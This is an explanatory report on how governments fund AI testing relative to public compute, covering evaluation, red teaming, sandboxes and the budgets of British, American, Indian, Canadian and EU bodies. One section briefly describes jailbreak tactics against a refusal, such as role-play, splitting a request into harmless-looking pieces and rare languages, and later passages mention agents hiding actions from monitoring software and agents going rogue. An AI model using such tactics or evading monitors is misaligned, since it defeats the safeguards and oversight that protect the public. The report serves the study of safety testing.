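# Public Compute for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming: Budgets, Test Infrastructure and National AI Safety Institutes

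## What public compute, evaluation and red teaming are

Public compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government pays for and opens to particular users, such as university researchers, startups or its own agencies. A government can buy and run a supercomputer, rent capacity from a cloud company, or give firms vouchers to spend with a private supplier. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), a survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, counts all three as public compute. Whichever method a government uses, it pays for more than the chips, which also need software to manage them and a building with cabling and cooling.

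Governments have owned supercomputers for decades, for work such as weather forecasting and climate research. Most of the computing capacity they now buy for AI serves people who build or use models. A few public bodies, the AI safety institutes, instead test whether the most advanced models are dangerous, which also takes computing capacity. When a government buys computing capacity for AI, how much of it should go to testing, and what must it buy? The second question is hard because testing uses machines differently from training, and many of the models that matter most run on hardware that no government owns.

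The main public programmes differ in how they supply computing power. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives academics, public bodies and companies time on government-funded AI supercomputers. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in which the government and private companies jointly provide computing capacity to researchers. Europe's AI Factories developed around the supercomputers of EuroHPC, an undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run machines together. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work) for startups, universities and industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed such schemes in October 2024 and listed four common aims, which did not include testing models for danger: scientific research, wider access to AI research, strategic technological capability and support for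 domestic industry.

### How the computing jobs differ

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model makes predictions about a batch of text, and a program measures the errors and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce them. For an advanced model, thousands of chips share each batch. Each chip computes its own corrections, and the chips must combine their results before the next batch can begin, so one slow connection delays them all. A training run therefore needs many chips with very fast connections for weeks or months, but it is easy to plan for because the developer picks the date and knows roughly how much work the run will take.

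Inference means running a trained model. The model receives a request as tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers use to measure and price model use, and writes its answer one token at a time. A large model may need several chips just to hold its parameters, and those chips need fast links to each other. But users' requests are independent of one another, so an operator can run many copies of the model in different places.

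Evaluation consists mostly of inference. A test of 500 questions with 20 attempts at each requires 10,000 separate requests. If one copy of the model would need a weekend to get through them, fifty copies would need about an hour. Both approaches use the same total GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, the unit in which public supercomputers allocate access), but running more copies gives the tester an answer sooner, which matters a good deal when a release is a week away.

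| | Training | Inference for users | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks or months in a single run | Seconds or minutes per request, for as long as the model is on offer | Hours to weeks per round of tests |
| Number of chips | Thousands or more at once | A few per copy of the model, with many copies | A few per copy; more copies mean an earlier finish |
| Connection between chips | Very fast across the whole cluster | Fast within each copy only | As for inference, plus ordinary servers for the test environment |
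| Predictability of demand | High: the developer sets the date | Moderate: it follows customers' habits | Low: it follows other people's release dates |

Some tests involve training. For example, a tester may train a model with published parameters a little further on harmful examples to find out whether a criminal could strip its safeguards. This takes far less computation than the original training, but the tester needs direct control of the parameters and the chips.

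British policy makes a similar division. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), assigns training to dedicated supercomputers with "tightly coupled" chips and uses cloud machines for "burst capacity", particularly for inference and for work that splits easily across sites. Most evaluation would belong in the cloud by that reasoning, but DSIT also promises the UK's institute a dedicated track on the AIRR for evaluation, red teaming and risk analysis, and wants that capacity to sit within "trusted environments". This is sensible because a tester may be holding details of an unreleased model, or instructions for a weapon that a model has written, and an ordinary rented server is a poor place to keep either.

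Experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said that AI companies often want flexible, on-demand access to compute, without having to bid for time on a large shared system. Government agencies tend to have special requirements for security and data governance. An AI safety institute has both needs, which makes it an unusual customer for both national supercomputers and cloud companies.

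### What testers do

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. A small evaluation might use 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, with answers that experts have agreed on in advance. The tester asks the model each question ten times and reports the share of correct answers.

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The red-teamer poses as a novelist and asks again, splits the request into twenty harmless-looking pieces, tries a rare language, and records whatever works. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, defines AI red teaming as "time-bound evaluation of risks posed by AI systems". That definition leaves out the adversary, which seems a mistake, but "time-bound"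 is a useful addition. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a search for ways around a safeguard has no natural end, so in practice it stops when the time or money runs out.

Much of the current concern is about agents. An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide by the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, gives the official US definition of an agent as at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. An agent repairing a faulty program reads the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again, perhaps a hundred times over. Each step is another call to the model, so one task can use far more tokens than one exam question. Because the steps happen in sequence, extra chips let a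 tester run more agents side by side but do little to shorten any single run.

An agent that can run commands can also do damage, so testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without affecting outside systems. For the repair job, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with a copy of the faulty program and no internet access would be enough. The tester deletes the virtual machine afterwards.

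A cyber range is more elaborate than a sandbox. It is a simulated computer network for practising attack or defence, with a score at the end. It might imitate a small firm's office with a dozen machines, where the agent starts on the receptionist's laptop and earns points for each step towards the payroll database. Sandboxes and ranges run largely on ordinary processors and storage, so a budget for GPUs alone won't cover them.

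In budgets, "sandbox" can also mean a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Such a scheme may be worthwhile, but it does not give testers a place to run a dangerous agent. The UK's October 2026 Budget, for example, included preparatory work on a "regulatory deployment sandbox" to help bring new technologies into use, as part of a cyber defence programme, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

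In the description of the testbed that NIST launched in July 2026, "sequestered" refers to the data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST presumably sequesters the data to stop developers from preparing their models for the questions. This is separate from confining an agent, though the word can cause a similar confusion.

### The British and American institutes

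The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), still describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Kyle (2025), then the Secretary of State for DSIT, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, in Munich on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. He told a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, from chemical and biological weapons to cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

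Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". In these documents SI means AI, regardless of how capable the system is.

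The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. According to its NIST page, its remit is wider than testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It examines foreign systems, including for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker). It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

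There is some doubt about how well CAISSI can carry out this remit. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News) that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told her anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear for the independence of the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

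The two institutes work together. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a ministerial answer in the House of Lords, mentions formal agreements between the British institute and its counterparts in the United States and Singapore. The British institute also coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which such institutes develop their methods together.

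### One model from training to retesting

A closed model runs only where its developer permits. Training takes months in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and an AI safety institute normally has no part in it.

The institute gets involved when a version of the model is nearly ready. CAISSI's scientists examine unreleased models, and the centre works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The British institute also tests the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026). In the simplest arrangement, the model's parameters stay with the developer. The institute sends prompts over a secure connection, and the model computes its answers on the developer's chips. If the test involves an agent, the sandbox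 can run on the institute's servers, which receive each command from the developer's machines and send back the result. The test then depends on hardware with two owners and may barely use public GPUs.

After release, the job becomes inference for paying customers, on the developer's machines or those of cloud companies that resell the model. An institute needs no capacity for that, but it does need some for retesting, because results from before release become outdated. Developers change their safeguards, outsiders discover new ways around them, and better scaffolding can bring out abilities that the first tests missed. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover assessments both before and after deployment. The chips still belong to the developer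 or its cloud supplier, but an institute can now buy tokens like any other customer.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so an institute can run the model without anyone's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISSI assessed it. According to NIST, CAISSI had evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. An institute can do all its testing of such models on GPUs that it owns, rents or receives from a national programme. The developer need not know which questions the testers asked, and the testers can alter the parameters. But unless the developer has offered early access, anyone in the world can download the model on the same day as the institute, and the release cannot be reversed if the testers find a problem.

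The number of GPUs an institute needs depends heavily on which models it means to test. It can do much of its testing of closed models with tokens and sandboxes, but for open-weight models it needs chips under its own control. Testing open-weight models is becoming more urgent. When the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open and closed models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

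## How national programmes divide money and machines

Governments that have announced both a computing programme and an AI testing body have given the computing programme far more money. In Britain it gets two to five times as much, depending on what you count, and in India's original plan it got about five hundred times as much. The table gives the headline sums, some of which are firm budgets, while others are pledges or requests that a legislature can still cut.

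| | Money for compute | Period | Capacity | Money for testing | Compute reserved for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over £1bn to expand the AIRR; up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | To 2030 | AIRR to grow from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30; £120m more, period unstated | A dedicated AIRR track, size unstated |
| US | $5bn pledge for AI in science; $46bn Pentagon request for government-owned AI infrastructure | No common period | No single total | About $10m a year | None identified |
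| EU | About €10bn for supercomputers and AI Factories; €20bn fund for "gigafactories" | 2021 to 2027 for the €10bn | 19 AI Factories; about 100,000 advanced chips planned per gigafactory | No separate institute; about €9m in contracts for outside help with testing | None identified |
| India | ₹10,372 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission, of which ₹4,563 crore for compute | Five years from 2024 | Over 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 | ₹20.46 crore for "safe and trusted AI" | None identified |
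| Canada | Up to C$2bn | Five years from 2024/25 | No single total | C$50m over five years | None identified |

### Britain's budgets in detail

The British institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, which press reports often give as its yearly budget. In its research and development plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £60 million in each of the following four years, or £240 million in all. An opinion column in Mint credits the institute with £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million, which could lead readers to mistake the four-year total for money on top of the annual budget.

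The October 2025 plan cut the institute's budget by 9 per cent in cash, and by more after inflation. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Over the same years, the department planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, from £8.8 billion to almost £10 billion. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of the £58.5 billion the department expected to spend on research and development over the four years.

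Computing capacity was meanwhile due to grow twentyfold, from the AIRR's 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to the 420 that DSIT wants by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. "AI" exaFLOPS measure the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI models tolerate, so the figures can't be compared with the ratings of older scientific supercomputers. Five per cent of the AIRR's planned 2030 capacity would equal all of its capacity in 2025.

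DSIT expects spending on the expansion to start low and pass £300 million in 2029. In its budget memorandum for 2026/27, DSIT (2026) reported a £150.3 million increase in capital spending by its Digital Economy Unit, mainly for the AIRR and for Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. Part of the increase buys shares in start-ups rather than machines, but the full increase is two and a half times the testing institute's budget for the year.

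The institute will receive an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards under the October 2026 Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period this covers, but the same announcement gives the AI Economics Institute an extra £23 million "over the next three years". If the testing institute's money also runs for three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Three years is a reasonable guess, since the government has already set capital budgets up to 2029/30. If the institute had to spend the money in two years, its budget would double for those years and then fall back.

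The same Budget put much more new money into AI security than into British AI companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security and £140 million for Sovereign AI and related schemes. Only the institute's £120 million, about 29 per cent of the security total, is clearly for testing AI models. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A further £70 million is for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million is for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence. These programmes use AI to protect against attacks rather than test whether a new model could help an attacker.

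Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit's work is closer to the institute's, but it starts after an incident has occurred.

### Two different sums of £2 billion

The British government has announced £2 billion for AI and up to £2 billion for compute. Despite the similar figures, the two packages have different contents. They also overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

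The first is the spending review settlement for the government's AI action plan. Highways Magazine reported that it covers 2026/27 to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the AIRR expansion, £240 million for the testing institute and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit as parts of the settlement. If the settlement covers the whole AIRR expansion, these three items total about £1.74 billion, leaving roughly £260 million for everything else, such as scholarships and a fund to help public services adopt AI.

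In the second package, set out in the *UK Compute Roadmap*, DSIT combines the AIRR expansion with up to £750 million for the supercomputer in Edinburgh. The first £2 billion could not cover the Edinburgh machine as well as the other large items, so the machine's funding presumably comes from elsewhere in the spending review. Adding the two packages together would count the AIRR twice.

The UK government says that UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. The annual amount is nearly seven times the institute's £60 million. The commitment overlaps with both earlier figures in ways that are hard to separate. It includes work that UKRI carries out for DSIT, which may include some of the same computing projects.

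### Working out the British ratio

The institute's £66 million is usually compared with a fifth of the AIRR's £1 billion, a ratio of 1 to 3. This ratio is fairly consistent with the official budgets, but it changes depending on which years and machines are counted.

| What is counted | Compute | Institute | Institute to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR expansion, 2025/26 to 2029/30 | £1,000m | £306m | 1 to 3.3 |
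| The same, with the institute's extra £120m | £1,000m | £426m | 1 to 2.3 |
| The same, with the Edinburgh supercomputer added | £1,750m | £426m | 1 to 4.1 |
| 2029 alone, without the extra £120m | £300m | £60m | 1 to 5 |

The first three rows assume that the £1 billion covers the five financial years from 2025/26, and that the institute spends all its new money by March 2030. If the £1 billion covers only the four years of the spending review, the first ratio becomes 1 to 4.2 and the second 1 to 2.8. Because DSIT has promised "over" £1 billion, the true gap is probably a little wider in every case except Edinburgh, where the £750 million is a maximum.

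The last row shows the trend under the plans made in 2025. Britain would have spent more on computing capacity each year while the institute's budget stayed flat, so the gap would have been widest at the end of the decade. An extra £40 million a year would bring the 2029 ratio back to 1 to 3.

### The other programmes

The American institute receives about $10 million a year, according to Mint. This fits with the Associated Press report that its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, and with the up to $10 million Congress set aside for it in 2024. American plans for computing are far larger. The $5 billion pledge for AI in science is about 500 times the institute's annual budget, and the Pentagon's $46 billion request is about 4,600 times that budget.

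These ratios are poor because they compare one year of spending with totals that may cover several years. If the science money lasts ten years, it would come to $500 million a year, and the ratio would be 1 to 50. The Pentagon figure is even harder to use because it is a request rather than an appropriation, and the armed forces want AI infrastructure for their own operations, most of which have little to do with research on models.

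India's figures are easier to compare because they come from one plan. In March 2024, the cabinet approved a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees for the IndiaAI Mission (about $1.25 billion at the time; a crore is ten million). The plan set aside 20.46 crore rupees, or roughly $2.5 million, for "safe and trusted AI", which is about 0.2% of the budget.

However, the whole mission also includes training courses, datasets and finance for start-ups. The ratio is 1 to 223 against the 4,563 crore for computing capacity alone. The money for "safe and trusted AI" also covers more than testing for danger. The first projects that the mission chose under that heading included work on reducing bias, protecting privacy and making models forget parts of their training data, which leaves even less for the sort of testing that the British institute does. India announced its own AI safety institute in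 January 2025, after the cabinet had fixed these sums, so the original plan may understate what the country now spends.

Canada falls in between. Its 2024 budget offered up to C$2 billion for computing over five years, 40 times the C$50 million it offered for a safety institute over the same period. Up to C$700 million of the computing money is meant to draw private investment into data centres, and up to C$300 million helps smaller companies pay for computing time. That leaves about C$1 billion for public supercomputers, 20 times the institute's budget.

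The European Union has no separate AI safety institute whose budget can be compared with its spending on computing infrastructure. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, and its staff do many things besides testing. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with AI safety, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The Commission's €20 billion fund for gigafactories is over two thousand times as large. The comparison is not fair, though, because the contracts buy expertise for a regulator that also has the legal power to demand information from developers.

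### Why the ratios are not like for like

An AI safety institute spends much of its budget on people. It needs machine-learning engineers, biologists and computer security specialists, and it competes for them with companies that pay far more. A computing programme spends mostly on chips, buildings and electricity. The ratio of the two budgets therefore doesn't show how computing capacity is split between testing and everything else.

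The error could be large. If the British institute spent a quarter of its £60 million on computing, that would be £15 million a year, against an average of £200 million for the AIRR expansion. The ratio would be about 1 to 13, instead of the 1 to 3 obtained by counting the institute's whole budget. The quarter is a made-up figure, and DSIT's published plans don't show whether it is too high or too low.

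The official budget can also understate the institute's resources, because part of the AIRR is for testing. If the institute's dedicated track came to 10 per cent of the expansion, it would be worth about £20 million a year and would raise the institute's effective resources by a third without changing that budget. The budget would also leave out computing time donated by developers or cloud companies.

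Timing can also distort the ratio for a single year, because a government buys a supercomputer in one or two large payments and uses it for perhaps five years, but pays salaries every month. The ratio can look very poor in the year a machine arrives and fairly good the year after. Totals over several years are more reliable, which is a reason to prefer the first rows of the British table to the last.

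British budget categories add little further distortion. The money for machines and the money for the institute buy different things, but both come largely from the capital budget rather than the one for day-to-day costs. This is because DSIT counts research and development as capital spending, and the institute appears in its research and development plans.

Testing need not receive as much funding as building. A testing-to-building ratio of 1 to 3 might be generous, and 1 to 500 might be adequate if tests were cheap enough. The ratios are useful mainly for comparing countries, and they vary so widely that accounting differences are unlikely to explain all of the variation. India would have had to spend over a hundred times as much under its safety heading to match the British proportion.

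### Who uses public machines

Much of the computing money is not for training AI models. The Edinburgh supercomputer will replace a machine that scientists use for modelling and simulation, and DSIT intends it to serve that work as well as AI. Simulating the Atlantic for climate research, for example, involves neither building nor testing an advanced AI model.

The AIRR's access rules favour science and business over the training of very large models. DSIT divides access into three tracks. The first offers short projects to public bodies, academics and companies. The second issues calls on national research priorities and gives successful applicants medium to long-term access. DSIT's examples of these priorities are engineering biology, nuclear fusion, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The third gives the testing institute dedicated capacity, and the Sovereign AI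 Unit has a similar arrangement. Each body decides how to use its capacity.

Many of these projects will involve some training. A materials scientist, for example, might train a modest model on laboratory results and then use it to pick promising compounds. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a leading chatbot. DSIT has also promised to keep a balance in the AIRR between systems suited to training and those suited to inference, but it has not said what the balance will be.

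Europe's access calls give a better idea of scale because they state the size of each allocation. The AI Factories offer companies a "playground" allocation of up to 5,000 GPU-hours, a "fast lane" of up to 50,000, and large-scale access above that. A start-up could run an eight-GPU server for 26 days with 5,000 GPU-hours, or a hundred GPUs for three weeks with 50,000. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 600 times the fast-lane maximum, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it released in 2024. A fast-lane allocation is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, and only the largest awards could support anything more ambitious.

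India's AI mission chose several companies and research groups to build large language models for Indian languages. It gave one of them, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 advanced GPUs for six months. Running constantly, those chips would deliver about 18 million GPU-hours, more than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Another project, the university-led BharatGen, received support of about 1,000 crore rupees, around fifty times the mission's original budget for safe and trusted AI.

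The United States is a counterexample to the claim that public computing programmes neglect AI safety and evaluation. When the NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024, its first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing and evaluation. The pilot made its first 35 awards that May. Later calls covered many other sciences, so this priority lasted only a few months. The awards also went to outside researchers. A university group can improve testing methods, but it does not normally examine models shortly before their release.

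Award lists are an unreliable guide to how much testing takes place because they usually name only the applicant and the scientific field. A start-up that sells AI evaluation tools could receive a European allocation and be recorded as a small business, and a biologist who measures how well a model designs proteins could be listed under medicine, so counting awards by field would miss both.

The most useful figure would be the British institute's share of Isambard-AI, but it appears not to have been published. The Bristol supercomputer, launched in July 2025 according to DSIT's annual report, provides most of the AIRR's present capacity. Its 5,448 GPUs can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. A 1 per cent share would give the institute 477,000 GPU-hours, nearly ten times Europe's fast-lane limit, and a 10 per cent share would give it 4.8 million. DSIT could make the share clear by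 publishing the hours used on each track, without revealing anything about the models the institute had tested.

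## Why budgets favour building and training over testing

The gap between spending on computing and spending on testing seems to have several causes rather than a single decision behind it. The plausible ones are the rules for classifying public spending, the way governments buy and allocate computers, politics, and costs that developers may be absorbing. Most of the evidence here is British because the British documents are the most informative on all of these. There is also a reasonable case that the gap is not a mistake, or that more money for computing wouldn't help testers much because they can't hire enough people.

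### Budget rules

Suppose a government can buy computing capacity for £10 million, with a working life of five years, or rent the same capacity from a cloud company for £2 million a year. Leaving out electricity and staff, both options cost £10 million over five years. But the purchase creates an asset and belongs in the capital budget, while pay-as-you-go rental normally counts as a running cost, which in Britain belongs in the resource budget. Buying tokens to test a model is like renting in this respect, because the tester owns nothing once the model has answered.

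Parliament votes on capital and resource budgets separately, so a department cannot freely move money between them. For 2026/27, DSIT sought £15.2 billion of capital and £918 million of resource, a ratio of about 17 to 1. An institute that mostly needs cloud machines and tokens might therefore have to compete with civil servants' pay and government websites for money from the much smaller resource budget.

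For example, the department's budget memorandum for that year shows that DSIT switched £21.5 million for cloud computing from capital to resource. The sum is about 0.1 per cent of the capital budget but 2.3 per cent of the resource budget, so it is far more noticeable after the move. The switch is weak evidence about testing, however, because DSIT recorded it under "Capability", its heading for corporate and running costs, and did not link it to the AI Security Institute.

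A second change in the same memorandum slightly favours ownership. From 2026/27, at the Treasury's direction, DSIT no longer counts depreciation (the yearly charge for an asset's loss of value) within its limit on resource spending. In the example above, the purchased machine's £2 million of yearly depreciation falls outside that limit, while the £2 million cloud bill stays inside it. The effect is probably small, because the Treasury had already ring-fenced depreciation, so departments could not spend savings from it elsewhere without permission.

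Australian officials have complained for years about the same problem in ordinary government IT. The Strategist's *Budget rules erode Australian government’s capacity to embrace technology*, an article on the commentary site of a defence and security think tank, points out that departments pay for cloud services from operating budgets, which inflation and repeated savings demands have squeezed. An "offset rule" also obliges departments to find savings for any new proposal. A government IT chief quoted in iTnews' *Govt CIOs criticise "broken" IT funding models* described an approval process built around "massive capital budgets" and hundreds of pages of specifications, which made little sense for a service with a monthly bill. But The Strategist's *Can the Australian public service rise to the cloud?* calls the distinction between capital and operating budgets a "self-imposed constraint",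 which the government could presumably relax.

This explanation has a serious problem when applied to AI testing in Britain, because DSIT lists the institute's budget under research, which counts as capital spending. HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* for 2025/26 requires departments to record research and development as capital spending even where they treat it as an expense in their accounts. To qualify, work must aim at new findings, involve original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and produce results that others could reproduce. Departments then include every cost directly attributable to the work except depreciation. That covers the pay of the people who do or manage it, such as biologists, and can cover cloud bills.

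DSIT's plans for the institute also extend to 2029/30, a year for which the government has set capital budgets but no resource budgets. If the £60 million is capital, a shortage of resource money can't explain why it isn't £120 million.

The rules could still matter for routine testing. HM Treasury counts the invention of new or better test methods as research, but excludes laboratories whose main purpose is to test products and check that they meet standards. If the institute spent £1 million on tokens to develop a test of whether agents can hide their actions from monitoring software, that would be research under any reading of the rules. If it spent another £1 million the following year running the finished test on eight new models, the work would look much more like product testing.

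The Treasury lets a unit count its full budget as research when practically all its activities qualify, so some routine work can be funded as research. An institute that spent most of its time on standard tests might lose that treatment and need resource funding instead. That would be perverse, since a standard test for every new model is one of the more useful things an institute could produce, but it doesn't seem to have happened yet. HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) appeared in March, and two months later DSIT was still listing the £60 million under research.

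Other details weaken the simple contrast between owned and rented machines. The capital budget covers some leases, so a long lease on particular machines may count as capital. DSIT records the AIRR expansion as capital spending, although it plans to include cloud computing in the expansion. DSIT's resource budget for 2026/27 was 36 per cent higher than the previous year's final budget, while its capital budget was 5 per cent higher. Most of the extra resource money was for government digital services and reorganisation, but the increase shows that the department was not holding down its running costs overall.

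### How governments buy and share out machines

Governments usually describe a supercomputer by its peak speed, which is the number of chips multiplied by the most calculations each could do per second in ideal conditions. This figure is easy to put in a contract and to announce. DSIT's target for the AIRR is 420 AI exaFLOPS, which it illustrates by calculating that a billion people with calculators would need 13,316 years to match one second of the machines' work. It also expects the new Edinburgh supercomputer to be powerful enough to rank among the five fastest in the world today.

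If the connections between its chips are good enough, a machine's peak speed is a reasonable guide to how fast it could train a model, but a poor one to how much testing it could support. Two machines with the same peak speed might differ greatly in memory, in ordinary processors for running sandboxes and in protection for an unreleased model. DSIT promises secure environments on all AIRR systems, but it sets no numerical target for them or for the number of tests the AIRR should be able to run in a week. Officials who have to meet a target in exaFLOPS therefore have good reason to spend any extra money on chips.

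UKRI is to create a "Living Benchmarks Library" of real computing jobs, so that future purchases rest on researchers' needs and "not theoretical metrics". This suggests that DSIT chose past machines by peak speed, although DSIT never says so. DSIT also worries that the present criteria exclude unusual chips because officials wrote them to compare established products. Researchers, suppliers and hardware designers will contribute jobs to the library. If the AI Security Institute contributed one too, such as an agent attacking a simulated office network, future suppliers would have to show how well their machines handled it.

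DSIT is much more direct about how machines are shared out, saying that past allocation "prioritised system utilisation over outcomes". Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that is busy, and public bodies want it to be high because an idle supercomputer looks wasteful. Suppose the managers of a 1,000-chip machine aim to keep 95 per cent of its chips busy, and a tester may need 100 chips at a day's notice. The managers can hold those chips idle, which limits utilisation to 90 per cent and misses the target, or they can interrupt somebody else's work. A lower target would help the tester, but running interactive tests on machines designed for queues of long jobs would still be technically difficult.

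The size of awards has a similar effect. Public programmes often award computing time in blocks for a named project, as Europe's AI Factories do, but testers can't always name a project in advance because they don't know which models companies will release. DSIT's new approach for the AIRR could make this worse, because its principles include "big bets over small wins" and not spreading capacity thinly. A two-week test of one model would be a small win at best, and may be valued even less if it finds nothing alarming.

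However, the institute's dedicated AIRR track exempts it from this competition, and DSIT has promised faster access in a crisis, including for security. These promises suggest DSIT understands the problem. They also show why machine design can't be the main reason for the difference in budgets, since a government that wanted more testing could spend the money on cloud machines and tokens and leave the supercomputers for scientists.

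### Sovereignty and its supporters

The political explanation is that spending on machines has supporters who know they will benefit, while spending on tests mostly does not. Their most common argument is sovereignty, which DSIT defines in computing as the ability to direct capacity to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support British research "on our own terms". DSIT does not equate this with self-sufficiency and expects to keep using foreign suppliers, but it wants the machines to be in Britain rather than relying only on "capacity rented from abroad". It also hopes that public purchases will help British chip designers prove their products and win larger customers.

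British technology firms have made the same case. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that UKAI, a trade body for hundreds of them, warned before the October 2026 Budget that reliance on foreign suppliers put the country at risk of "becoming a vassal state". UKAI wanted more investment in British AI and computing. After the Budget, Mark Boost, head of the cloud company Civo, welcomed the new money but complained that public cloud spending had gone to large American companies for years. Boost may well be right, but Civo would also gain if the government bought more from British suppliers.

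Jobs and growth also make building more appealing. A minister can open a supercomputer in a particular city or promise skilled work near a new data centre. Officials can also readily put a value on research. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings in £2 of private investment and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. Nobody can estimate with much confidence the value of a test that led a company to fix a safeguard, because the attack it may have prevented never happened.

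DSIT's measures of success have the same slant. The list in its 2026/27 memorandum includes the number of new "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion), investment in research-intensive firms, and the share of businesses that use AI. Under the heading "Technology You Can Trust", DSIT counts adults and children who encounter harmful content online. It has no measure for AI models tested or dangerous abilities found. Officials may still support work that the list omits, but a unit whose work isn't measured there has a harder time asking for money.

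Existing computing facilities also have an advantage in budget decisions because people already rely on them. Most of Britain's public research computing systems were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of July 2025, and scientists were already asking for more time on them than the operators could give. Their users will protest if the government doesn't replace them. The Strategist argues that Australian governments rarely stop an existing activity to pay for a new one, because they don't like disappointing the people who rely on it. AI testing is new almost everywhere, and few people rely on it.

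The October 2026 Budget fits this explanation poorly. Despite the lobbying for sovereignty, the AI Security Institute got £120 million, as much as the combined total for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and a Sovereign AI procurement scheme, which got £60 million each. The Sovereign AI Unit already had up to £500 million, but a government controlled by its technology lobby would be unlikely to have given the institute so much.

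Testing also has some organised supporters. An executive at Veeam, a software company that sells data protection, specifically praised the institute's £120 million, and one at the security company Sophos welcomed the wider spending on cyber defence. Such companies sell protection against the dangers the government is worried about. They may be readier to support tests for cyber-attack risks than, say, tests of whether a model could help someone make a virus.

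### Testing as a shared public good

Even without pressure from lobbyists, a government might spend too little on testing because other countries benefit without paying. When Britain finds a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, users in Japan and Brazil are also safer, though neither country paid for the test. Economists call such testing a public good because one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay.

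Suppose a test costs £3 million and spares each of ten countries £1 million of harm. The total benefit is £10 million, so the test is worth running. But a country that pays for it alone loses £2 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. If they all wait, nobody runs the test. Computing capacity is different, because a government can reserve its supercomputer for its own researchers and companies.

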